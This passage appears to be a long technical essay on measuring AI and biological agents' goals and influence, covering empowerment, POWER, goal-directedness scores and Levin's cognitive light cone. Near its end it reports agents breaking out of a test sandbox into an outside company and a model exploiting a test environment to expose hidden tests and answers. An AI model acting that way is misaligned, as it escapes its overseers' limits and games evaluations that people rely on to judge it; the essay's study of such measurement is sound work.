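Goal revelation can fall short because different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours may lead to the same outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, watching the agent can reveal at most 1 bit about its goal. Distant goals are especially likely to have this problem. A gardener who wants an avenue of mature oaks and one who only wants saplings by her gate will both dig holes this week.

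Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor that works when one outcome can satisfy several goals. Let P be how often the person attains the goal they are pursuing, and q the chance that the same events satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. Goal revelation is then at least

P log₂ (P/q) + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − q)].

For the four beds, P is 0.9 and q is 0.9/4 = 0.225, which gives 1.50 bits. An analyst can estimate P and q from logs that record which goal the person was pursuing and which goals the outcome satisfied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this measure to monitor how much power the users of a deployed AI system retain, but not to train the system, because training on a measure makes it unreliable.

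The analyst would also have to check that P is greater than q. In the garden with swapped pipes, P is zero, but the formula still gives 0.37 bits because always missing a goal is also informative.

### How often the scores agree

To compare the scores in worlds not designed to separate them, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 starting states. The person took one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a candidate goal.

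Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The best state was the same for empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and for goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this agreement by comparing it to a coin flip. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated scores would agree only 2% of the time. The misses were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement was weaker in environments with more actions and outcomes.

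These environments favour agreement, as the paper acknowledges, because they contain no irrelevant switches or swapped pipes. The results suggest that empowerment is a fair guide to attainable goals when every outcome matters to some goal, but they don't show how good a guide it is when many outcomes matter to none.

### POWER, an average over many goals

Turner and colleagues bring in goals without asking which one the agent has. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state, and average over many of them:

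POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards at each step.

Suppose each place in a garden has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the gardener is locked in the shed for good, her POWER is ½, the average of one draw. If she is in the greenhouse and can either stay there or move to the orchard and stay there, her POWER is ⅔, the average of the better of two draws. If she can visit the orchard but has to come back the next day, her POWER is 0.59 with γ = 0.9.

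Extra options add less and less to POWER. If she can reach nine places in one step and stay in any of them, her POWER is 0.90. With ninety-nine such places, it rises only to 0.99, while her one-step empowerment more than doubles, from 3.17 to 6.63 bits.

POWER assumes that the agent acts as well as possible for each reward function, so swapping the pipes in the garden would not change it. It does depend on which reward functions are averaged. If they reward only being in the shed, the shed has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of choosing the rewards, a state has at least as much POWER as another if its options include a copy of the other state's options.

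This choice changes the result for the board of switches. If every arrangement of the switches has its own random reward, the switches add to POWER just as they add to empowerment. If the rewards depend only on which room the person is in, the switches add nothing. POWER can therefore exclude irrelevant influence, but only if the investigator already knows what is irrelevant. It also doesn't measure what the agent itself wants, since an average over a thousand reward functions is the same whichever of them the agent has.

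### Inferring goals from behaviour

To find out what an agent wants, an investigator has to look at what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, calculates how much it helps:

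1. Choose which variables are the agent's decisions and which outcomes its goal might concern.
2. Choose a utility function, which scores each outcome.
3. For every level of success the agent could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a range of models, from an agent that does as badly as possible, through one that acts at random, to one that does as well as possible.
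4. Find the model that best predicts what the agent does.
5. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

In one example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model of its behaviour is a mouse that wants cheese and succeeds 80% of the time. Under this model, the natural logarithm of the probability of the mouse's actual moves averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for an even guess. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

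A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They note that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would distinguish this mouse from one that always moves toward the cheese.

If the utility function is unknown, the investigator tries many and keeps the highest score. When the outcomes include the agent's own actions, trying a wide enough range of functions makes the result meaningless, because one of them will reward exactly what the agent did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

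### Why distant goals are hard to detect

MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for outcomes it can't affect. If nothing the retired teacher does can change the oceans, her score for them is zero however much she cares about them. The measure can therefore detect a goal only within the range of the agent's influence.

It also tends to favour nearer goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the later outcome. If the gardener's digging affects the avenue a century from now only through next spring's saplings, she scores at least as high for the saplings as for the avenue. This helps to detect that she has some goal, because the evidence appears long before the oaks are grown.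 But an investigator who picked the highest-scoring outcome could mistake the saplings for her final goal and miss the avenue.

An experiment in the paper shows a similar bias towards narrow goals. A simulated agent crossed a small grid beside a cliff, with wind sometimes pushing it towards the edge. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and calculated the best behaviour each time. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score calculated without knowing the goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to want only those.

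Computing the score requires running different policies in the environment, so records alone are not enough. The score also depends on the situations where the agent is tested. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of the evidence the chosen variables provide, and warn that a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

### Objections to measuring goals at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. In one example, a mouse moves through a grid without cheese. Every path is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole then depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes.

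These examples count against the score if it is supposed to be a property of the mouse, but they matter little if it measures evidence, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or save the cheese for later. They ask how anyone could distinguish a goal with a given list of conditions from the same goal with one added condition.

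This matters for the scale of goals because one of those conditions is how far away a goal lies. Behaviour can still distinguish particular pairs of goals. If the gardener stops planting when she hears that a new road will destroy the avenue in sixty years, she probably cared about the decades after that. But each test compares only the goals that someone thought to compare, out of an unlimited number of possible goals.

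Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the basic method treats the agent as acting alone. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside the system may not be easier. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, since a different classifier, or one trained on the networks' activity instead of their weights, might have succeeded.

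They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead, but acknowledge that these may become outdated as people use AI agents in new ways. They also say that the existing measures are not "fundamentally misguided" and may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept those conditions, since their own list of limitations includes the choice of variables.

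Rajcic and Søgaard view a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and others more favourably. It first tests what a system can do, then calculates the best result the system could achieve on a larger task with those abilities. If the system does worse than that, this suggests it is unwilling rather than unable to do better. The method directly addresses the confusion between capacity and goals, but only for a task the investigator has already chosen.

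### Scoring influence and goals separately

A simpler approach is to give influence and goals separate ratings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on efficacy and on goal complexity, as well as on autonomy and generality. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system with slight control over physical objects gets the same rating as one with complete control over a simulation. These are their ratings for four systems, the newest of which dates from 2024:

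| System | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 |

The last two rows have the same goal complexity but different efficacy, so one rating can change without the other, although they mostly rise together in this small sample.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment as one way to measure a system's control over its environment. They describe it as a value from 0 to 1, but empowerment in bits can exceed 1, so an investigator would first have to divide it by some maximum.

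Their other scale, goal complexity, rises with the number of subgoals and the difficulty of balancing them, not with how far the goals extend. Repairing a watch is complex but confined to a workbench, while opening a single sluice gate can be enough to flood a valley. The scale also rates the goals a system is able to pursue, which is closer to a capability than to what the system wants.

### What high empowerment is evidence for

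Low empowerment can rule out achieving some goals. In a deterministic world, an agent with 1 bit of closed-loop empowerment can bring about only two courses of events, so at most two of eight mutually exclusive goals are achievable. High empowerment removes that obstacle, so an agent with far-reaching goals can achieve them if its influence extends to the things those goals concern.

An agent's capacity for large-scale influence is not evidence that it has large-scale goals. If a gardener has the key to a sluice because it came with her plot, she would have it whether or not she wanted a flood, so finding it in her shed doesn't change the probability that she wants one. Evidence about her goals has to come from something that depends on them, such as whether she replants oaks after a storm.

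Going out of her way to get the key would be some evidence that her goals are large, but less than it might seem, because a gardener who only wanted to save her beans from a drought would also have a reason to get it. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, including many where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

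## Computing a cognitive light cone from behaviour

Levin's cognitive light cone is a region around an agent that is meant to show how far its goals extend in space and time. Levin borrowed the name from physics, where the much larger future light cone of an event contains every place and time that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. The cones published so far for living things appear to be sketches, and the closest thing to a computed one comes from a simulated embryo.

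### From a tick to a human

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) defined the boundary of a self as the events in space and time that the self can "measure, model, and try to affect". His diagram puts the agent at the centre. The vertical axis is time, with the past below the agent as far back as it can remember and the future above as far ahead as it can anticipate. The horizontal axis represents all three dimensions of space and shows how far away the agent can sense and try to change conditions.

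A tick's region is tiny because it senses and acts only next to its body and has little memory. A dog has a longer memory, but Levin thinks nobody could get it to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans remember for about a century, anticipate events decades ahead and sometimes try to change conditions across the planet. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, start with a simpler organism, a bacterium that tracks the sugar concentration around it. A human can buy sugar to bake a cake, or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century.

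These extents are informal judgements. Levin called the scheme "semi-quantitative" in 2019 and wrote that it needed much more work before researchers could readily apply it to animals or AI.

### Cells joined by electrical signals

The idea came from research on how cells build and repair bodies. A salamander can regrow a leg from wherever it was cut, and growth stops when the leg is complete. If experimenters move a tadpole's eyes and jaws to the wrong places, the organs take unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog face. A single cell can't track the length of a leg, so Levin attributes the goal to the group of cells.

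Cells coordinate partly through gap junctions, channels that let electrical signals and small molecules pass between neighbours. Connected cells can respond to conditions across a whole tissue, whereas a lone cell can measure only the conditions at its surface. Levin regards cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell cut off from its neighbours' signals goes back to looking after itself. In his account, the cell's goals shrink in space from an organ to one cell, and in time from decades to perhaps a year.

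He cites experiments in which changing the voltage of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles made pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer. The opposite change stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results are good evidence that electrical signals help keep cells working on the body's plan, but the experiments did not measure the size of any cell's goals.

Flatworms called planarians provide better evidence of a stored goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, describe experiments that altered the voltage pattern across a worm's body. The worm still looked normal, with one head, but when researchers cut it, the middle piece grew two heads. The resulting worms kept regrowing two heads after later cuts. The voltage pattern therefore specified the shape the worm would build after an injury, and that shape could differ from its current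 one.

### What belongs inside the cone

The 2019 definition mixes sensing, prediction and influence with goals. The gardener can predict an eclipse, which would extend her region in time, and she could flood the valley, which would extend it in space, but she wants neither. Elsewhere in the same paper, Levin describes the boundary more narrowly, as the most distant events that a system can measure and "attempts to regulate". This description excludes the eclipse and the flood.

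Later definitions start from goals, but they differ in what else they require:

| Source | What sets the size of the cone |
|---|---|
| Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks* | the goals toward which an agent can expend energy |
| Chis-Ciure and Levin | the goals a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles |
| Pezzulo and Levin | the largest goal a system can pursue |

Suppose the retired teacher who cares about the oceans writes letters about them. She is pursuing a goal that involves the oceans and spending energy on it, so they are inside her cone by the first and third definitions. They are outside it by the second, because she can't reliably achieve that goal.

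The word "can" causes another problem. The gardener can pursue a flood, because nothing prevents her from adopting that goal. If the cone includes every goal an agent could adopt, it measures a capacity again. Pezzulo and Levin still describe the cone as covering memory, prediction and control, so the later wording does not fully separate goals from those abilities.

In 2022, Thomas Doctor, Levin and colleagues extended the idea to care, linking the size of an agent's goals to its concern for others. Pezzulo and Levin list a "radius of care" among the cone's dimensions, the range of outcomes and other beings an agent takes into account. Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, give care a more testable meaning, as the distance at which events can stress an agent into acting. If the gardener waters her neighbour's wilting plants but ignores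 a stranger's across the valley, her care extends as far as the neighbour. An investigator could observe this, but would have to check that she wasn't just keeping pests out of her own garden.

### A radius computed in a simulated embryo

Shreesha and Levin simulated an embryo as a 30 by 30 grid of cells. The cells were of two types and started in a scrambled arrangement, and their target arrangement was a smiling face. A cell counted as stressed if it was the wrong type for its position. Stressed cells moved by swapping places, but cells already in the right position blocked their way. In one version of the model, a stressed cell could share its stress with the cells blocking it, which then opened a temporary path.

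At each stage of development, Shreesha and Levin recorded the greatest distance at which one cell changed what later happened to another. With stress sharing, this distance was 30 at the first stage and fell to zero by stage 85. Without it, the distance started at 5 and reached zero by stage 10.

They call the result both a "radius of influence" and a "radius of concern", but it measures only influence. Both embryos had the same target, a pattern covering the entire grid, so a measure of goal size should have given them the same value. The radius also fell to zero when cells stopped affecting one another, although the target had not changed. The comparison used only one embryo of each kind.

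Shreesha and Levin have stronger evidence that stress sharing is useful. They evolved populations of embryos over 1,000 generations and repeated each experiment ten times. Populations with stress sharing formed the face after about 400 generations, whereas those without it never fully did. They also found that an outside observer could not work out the target from the pattern of stress during development. An investigator trying to infer goals from behaviour could face the same difficulty.

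### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin did calculate something for living organisms, but it was a different quantity. Their search efficiency is

K = log₁₀ (τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_blind is the average cost of reaching a goal by random moves and τ_agent is the agent's own average cost. A K of zero means the agent does no better than chance, and each additional unit means it is ten times more efficient.

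Their first case is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food. They estimated that random wandering would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, about ten times the length of the cell. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds. The ratio is 150 to 200, so K is 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for random movement halves the estimated wandering time, which lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

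The second case is a planarian in water containing barium chloride, which destroys its head. Over 37 days, the worm grows a new head that tolerates the chemical, with about 2,700 genes changing their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin assumed that tolerance depends on finding the right combination of ten of these genes:

1. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
2. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
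3. The worm took about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a conservative estimate, but it depends heavily on the figure of ten genes. If tolerance required the right three genes, K would be about 3. A blind search would also finish sooner if many combinations worked. They acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search used for comparison, and that this search must be subject to the same costs and constraints as the agent.

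K measures how well an agent pursues a goal, but its formula doesn't include the goal's size. Suppose the gardener's secateurs are in one of 100 drawers in a shed. Opening drawers at random would take 100 attempts on average, but she remembers the right one and opens it first, so K is log₁₀ 100 = 2. A water engineer who goes straight to the one faulty valve among 100 across a city also has a K of 2, even though the engineer's goal concerns a much larger area.

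Chis-Ciure and Levin's framework also includes a horizon, which is closer to a measure of reach in time. For the amoeba it is about 0.3 seconds, the time the chemical signal takes to spread across the cell. They describe this value as an educated guess. For the planarian it is about six hours, the length of one phase in the division of its stem cells. Both values are delays in processes inside the organism, and neither shows how distant an outcome can be and still affect what the organism does.

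### Displacing things to see what the agent puts back

A more direct way to measure goals would be to disturb things at different distances and see which ones the agent restores. None of the papers that define the cone gives a complete procedure for this, so the one below combines published pieces. In 2019, Levin proposed using experiments to find a system's set points (the values it works to maintain) and how far its measurements and actions reach in space and time. His 2023 definition adds that the agent can spend energy on its goals. Search efficiency adds a comparison with a null model.

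1. Choose a variable, its distance from the agent and a delay, meaning how much warning the agent gets before the variable changes.
2. Displace the variable, and make sure the agent could detect the change or the warning.
3. Record whether the agent acts to restore it, and what this costs in energy, time or lost opportunities.
4. Repeat the test with the agent disconnected, or with its actions replayed from another day.
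5. Count as correction only the improvement over these comparisons.
6. Repeat at other distances and delays, and map where correction stops.

Suppose a house has a living room, a kitchen and a bedroom in a row, all at 20°C. A thermostat in the living room controls a boiler that heats all three rooms equally. An investigator runs a portable cooler in one room at a time and waits for the temperatures to settle, first with the boiler's output fixed and then with the thermostat in control. In a simple model of heat flow between the rooms, the results might be:

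| Room with the cooler | Change there, boiler fixed | Change there, thermostat on | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | −5°C | 0°C | 100% |
| Kitchen | −4°C | −2°C | 50% |
| Bedroom | −5°C | −4°C | 20% |

With a cut-off of 10%, the whole house would be inside the thermostat's cone. But the thermostat corrects the kitchen and bedroom temperatures only by accident. Cooling the kitchen also cools the living room by 2°C, and the thermostat responds by turning on the boiler, which warms every room.

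Two checks show that the thermostat's goal covers only the living room, although its influence covers all three rooms. If a separate heater keeps the living room at 20°C while the cooler runs in the kitchen, the boiler does no extra heating and the kitchen stays cold. When the cooler is in the living room, the thermostat leaves the kitchen 3°C too warm and the bedroom 4°C too warm.

If the investigator draws the agent's boundary to include a householder who turns up the bedroom radiator whenever she feels cold there, the agent's goals cover the bedroom too.

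Requiring a system to expend effort excludes things that return to their original state passively, such as a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. The marble uses only the energy that the push gave it, whereas the thermostat burns extra fuel. The marble would still count under a proposal by Heylighen that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to an attractor, a state it tends towards, after a disturbance. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses this proposal alongside tests of four moving creatures in Lenia, a simulated world of continuously changing patterns, in which information in the creatures' surroundings was blocked. The study leaves open whether the geometry of attractors is enough for a general measure of goal-directedness.

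A thermostat can pass the test without having a rich mental life. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, treats pursuing goals as the core of being a self, but warns that attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats doesn't improve prediction or control.

### Testing the time axis

An ordinary thermostat does not respond to a cold night until the room cools, so its reach into the future is zero. Suppose a newer model receives weather forecasts and starts the boiler two hours before the cold arrives. This two-hour lead does not establish how far ahead its goals extend. Starting earlier would only waste fuel, so the thermostat would behave the same way if its goals also covered tomorrow.

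To test a longer delay, the investigator needs a disturbance that only early action can counter, such as a cold spell next week for which the thermostat has to order fuel today. Even then, the thermostat could be ordering fuel by a learned rule, without planning, like the gardener who sows beans out of habit.

An investigator should report how long an agent maintains a goal separately from how far ahead it acts. An old thermostat may have kept a living room at 20°C for thirty years while responding only to the current temperature. When Levin describes cancer as a shrinking of the time horizon, he includes the decades over which normal cells maintain a body. By that standard, the thermostat's horizon would be thirty years.

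### Goals that the test misses

The map can include only variables that someone thought to displace. An investigator who disturbed the gardener's beds and fences but never her saplings would miss the avenue of oaks. Testing each variable separately can also miss a goal about how variables relate. If a heating system kept three rooms at the same temperature as each other, whatever that temperature was, it would not respond to cooling all three by the same amount.

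Adding more candidate goals doesn't necessarily identify the right one. *CellTarget* is a method for inferring what cells are optimising from the rates of their chemical reactions. In cultures of hamster cells, a longer list of candidate goals did not improve its match with the measurements. The method spread the weight over more goals because several explained the data equally well.

The test can also make goals look too large. A gardener who walks ten kilometres to repair the reservoir wall may only want water for her beans. The investigator could give the beans another water supply and see whether she still goes.

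A lack of correction is also hard to interpret. If the boiler could warm the rooms by only 3°C, the living room would stay 2°C too cold with the cooler running, but the boiler would be running at full power, which would show that the thermostat was still responding. The investigator therefore has to record the agent's effort as well as the result. This also helps when a regulator works so well that the variable never visibly moves.

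Measuring the cone by effort requires deciding how much effort counts, since a person who gives one coin to a global charity has spent something on a planetary goal. Reporting how much an agent will give up to correct a disturbance at each distance would be more informative than drawing a single boundary around everything it has ever put effort into.

### Why one volume cannot rank every agent

Pezzulo and Levin allow goals to have a size "in space/time or in other spaces". For example, biologists describe cells as moving through spaces of gene activity or body shape. In such a space, a planarian might travel from one pattern of gene activity to another, or from one head to two. These changes have no common unit with a dog's walk across a field. Converting them all to energy would provide one, but we would then be comparing how much energy the changes use.

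Measuring cognitive light cones in metres and days still doesn't give a clear ranking, because the result depends on how distance and time are combined. Pezzulo and Levin point out that a honey bee may pursue goals over a fairly large area but only a short time. Suppose a bee's goals extend 1,000 metres and one day, while a gardener cares only about things within five metres of her over the next year. Levin's diagram represents all of space on one axis. Multiplying distance by time on that diagram gives the bee 1,000 metre-days and the gardener 1,825. If we use the volume of space instead, we cube the distance, and the bee's total is about 22,000 times the gardener's.

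One way to avoid this is to keep the dimensions separate. *Cognition spaces* (2026) places cognitive systems on three axes: agency, computational complexity and the complexity of interactions between agents. Insect colonies combine simple individuals with dense interactions, while current artificial systems have high computational complexity but low agency. The same approach would work for the cone, with one figure for distance and another for time, although the paper's own axes don't measure how far goals extend.

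We could still compare some cones. The bacterium's goals extend less far than the human's in both space and time, so its cone is smaller however we combine the two. The bee's goals extend further in space than the gardener's but less far in time, so which has the larger cone depends on how the investigator weights space against time.

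## Why empowerment has no single value for a language-model agent

In a maze, most inputs to an empowerment calculation are fixed in advance. The agent has five possible moves, and each takes one step and ends in a known cell. A language-model agent has no fixed list of moves with known results. A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. When the model writes text in a certain format, the program carries it out as a tool call, such as a web search or a command, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The full record of this text is called the transcript.

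In this section, "reach" means influence, mainly the influence an agent could have. The same agent's empowerment can be thousands of bits or zero, depending on what the investigator counts as the state, the action and the step.

### What belongs to the agent and what to its world

Suppose the gardener puts a language-model agent in charge of her watering. It can read a soil sensor, open or shut the hose valve, edit a file containing the watering schedule, use the web and send her messages.

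The state could be the transcript alone. It could also include the agent's files, the valve and the soil, every website the agent can reach, and what the gardener believes about her garden. An action could be a token, a message or a tool call.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) treat this reasoning as part of the agent's policy, along with its prompt and memories, which puts the reasoning inside the agent. Counting each token of reasoning as an action would give the same model a far larger set of actions, just as counting the hose timer as part of the gardener gives her more actions.

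### The transcript problem

Empowerment was first defined by what the agent senses, and a language-model agent senses text. That text includes everything it has written itself.

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. Choosing one of them conveys up to

100 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 1,661 bits.

If the transcript is treated as what the agent senses, each possible message produces a different reading. The agent's empowerment is therefore 1,661 bits in every state, regardless of what the message does. For twenty messages, it is about 33,200 bits. This is an extreme case of the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which no state is better than any other.

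One fix is to leave out the agent's own text and count only what the tools return. This loses little, because a note the agent writes to itself still counts if it later changes what the tools return. But the tools can also return the agent's own text. An error message often repeats the command the agent mistyped, and opening a file the agent saved returns everything it wrote there. The investigator would have to remove these echoes, but a file the agent wrote is also a real change to the computer.

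Measuring the state of the world instead of the agent's reading doesn't remove the problem either. Song and colleagues define their measure this way to capture the agent's true influence. One of their test environments is a puzzle with 81 possible arrangements, so the agent's influence over the arrangement can't exceed log₂ 81 = 6.34 bits, however much it writes. On an ordinary computer, though, the state includes the disk, and each possible message leaves the disk in a different state when saved, so the value is again 1,661 bits.

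A stricter repair is to fix a list of outcome variables before the test. For one 100-token message from the gardening agent, the results could be:

| What the investigator reads afterwards | Valve connected | Valve unplugged |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 1,661 bits | 1,661 bits |
| The valve's position on each of the next 30 days | 30 bits | 0 bits |
| The valve's position tonight | 1 bit | 0 bits |

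Only empowerment measured over the transcript stays the same when the valve is unplugged. When empowerment is measured over a fixed list, writing more text doesn't raise the agent's score unless the text changes something on the list.

The drawback is that the investigator now has to decide which outcomes matter. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as task-independent, meaning that it needs no specific goal or external reward. Choosing a list of outcomes brings back some of the judgement that task-independence was meant to avoid, and two investigators with different lists will get different values for the same agent. A short list can also overlook side effects, as the gardener overlooked her rhododendron, while a very long one can be dominated by outcomes nobody cares about, like the board of switches beside the four rooms.

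### Why a random typist scores as high as a strong model

Suppose the valve is shut each morning and opens if the agent types the ten characters "open valve". A strong model can always type the command, and it chooses to do so on a random half of days. A weak model tries equally often but types the command correctly one time in five, so it opens the valve on one day in ten. A third agent types ten characters at random from the 26 letters and the space. At one attempt per second, it would take about 6.5 million years on average to open the valve once.

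All three have an empowerment of 1 bit over the valve, because the maximum covers even action sequences that an agent would almost never produce. Schneider and colleagues call empowerment "a property of the state s alone". For a language-model agent, empowerment therefore describes the interface, and any model with the same tools and number of steps gets the same score.

This matters less for a robot with five moves, because even a random controller will soon try every short sequence. A command line accepts whole programs, and random typing would almost never produce a useful one.

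The interface value is still useful to someone deciding which tools to provide. If the gardener wants to know the most any agent could do with her valve, she should not lower the value because the current model is weak, since she might replace that model next month. But she can't learn from the interface value how much difference the replacement would make.

An investigator can distinguish the models by conditioning on the policy each one follows. Song and colleagues do this with effective empowerment, the mutual information between actions and later states under that policy. In the valve example, effective empowerment is 1 bit for the strong model, 0.469 bits for the weak one and almost zero for the random typist.

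This repair no longer measures what the agent could do. If the gardener tells the strong model to leave the valve alone and it obeys, its score falls to zero although its abilities are unchanged. The score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt. Song and colleagues also condition on the current state, so an agent that opened the valve exactly when the soil was dry would score zero as well, because the state of the soil would determine its action. A reliable agent can therefore score lower than one that acts at random, which is another form of the regulator problem.

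An investigator could try a compromise, which is not an established measure. Treat the gardener's instruction, "open it" or "leave it shut", as the input, and calculate the capacity from the instruction to the valve:

| | Empowerment | Influence under its own policy | Capacity from instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Weak model | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.114 bits |
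| Random typist | 1 bit | almost 0 | 0 bits |

The last column shows what the gardener can do through the agent, assuming that the strong model always obeys and the weak one never opens the valve when told to leave it shut. An agent that ignored her and opened the valve whenever it chose would score zero, so this measure would miss the agent's own influence, which she might most want to know about.

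We could also calculate empowerment from the agent's own model of the world, which could leave out commands the agent doesn't know. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel that might help recover this model. They proved that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an algorithm can extract this model from the agent's policy. But the extracted model matches the real environment more closely the more capable the agent is, so for a highly capable agent the calculation would give almost the same value as one based on the interface. The two values would differ most for weak agents, whose models are the hardest to extract accurately.

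### An environment with no known edge

Calculating a capacity requires knowing the possible results and their probabilities. In a maze, the investigator can list every cell where the agent might end up. The investigator can't make such a list for an agent connected to the web, because the agent can send requests to any site that accepts them, and each site may pass information to others.

Overlooking a possible outcome can change the empowerment value only slightly, even when that outcome would be disastrous. Suppose the investigator believes that the agent can operate only the hose valve, and reports 1 bit. If the agent's web browser can also open a control page for the reservoir's sluice, the correct figure is 2 bits, and the missing bit is the agent's ability to flood the valley.

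Researchers usually deal with this by testing agents in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be isolated. They can then list what is inside, but the result applies only while the sandbox stays isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, an outside company.

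The list can also be too short inside a test. In June, METR (2026) described an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included code that exploited the test environment to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An empowerment calculation based on the routes the task designers intended would have left out both.

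An investigator can address this by choosing a boundary and reporting a lower limit, such as "at least 1 bit of influence over the valve, with web access off". Adding more variables can raise this figure but never lower it. The figure doesn't measure the agent's total influence, and a low value doesn't show that the agent is safe to connect to something else.

### Steps that take a second or a month

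Empowerment over a given number of steps depends on what the investigator counts as a step. If a step is one token, the gardening agent has no influence over the valve until it has written a complete command, whereas if a step is a tool call, it has 1 bit of influence from the first step. Because models divide text into tokens differently, two models with the same tools could also have different empowerment curves if steps are tokens.

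Tool calls don't provide a fixed unit of time either. Reading the soil sensor might take a second and soaking a bed half an hour, so ten calls could take ten seconds or five hours. One call can also replace many. An agent that sets the valve separately each day needs thirty calls to control a month's watering, but it can get the same 30 bits of influence in one call by writing the whole month into the schedule file.

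Song and colleagues avoid choosing a single horizon by sampling the later state after a random number of steps, with longer delays less likely. They still measure delay in steps, and their estimates use states from recorded runs, so the estimates exclude changes that appear only after a run ends.

Some of the agent's most lasting effects would be in that missing period. The schedule keeps opening the valve after the agent has stopped. Code merged into a software project's shared version can keep running for years after the agent that wrote it has finished.

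An investigator can include these effects by reading the listed variables at fixed times after the run. Suppose the agent chooses between two schedules in a run lasting two minutes. Each week, there is a one-in-ten chance that the gardener replaces the schedule with her own, and the file shows when she has done so. The capacity from the agent's choice to the file is then the chance that its schedule is still there:

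| Time after the run | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.9 bits |
| 10 weeks | 0.35 bits |
| 1 year | 0.004 bits |

Measuring in weeks makes agents with different tools easier to compare, but it makes the test slow and expensive. It also makes the result depend on what other people do. The table would change if the gardener checked her files more often, even if the agent and its tools stayed the same.

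### METR's time horizon as a rival measure

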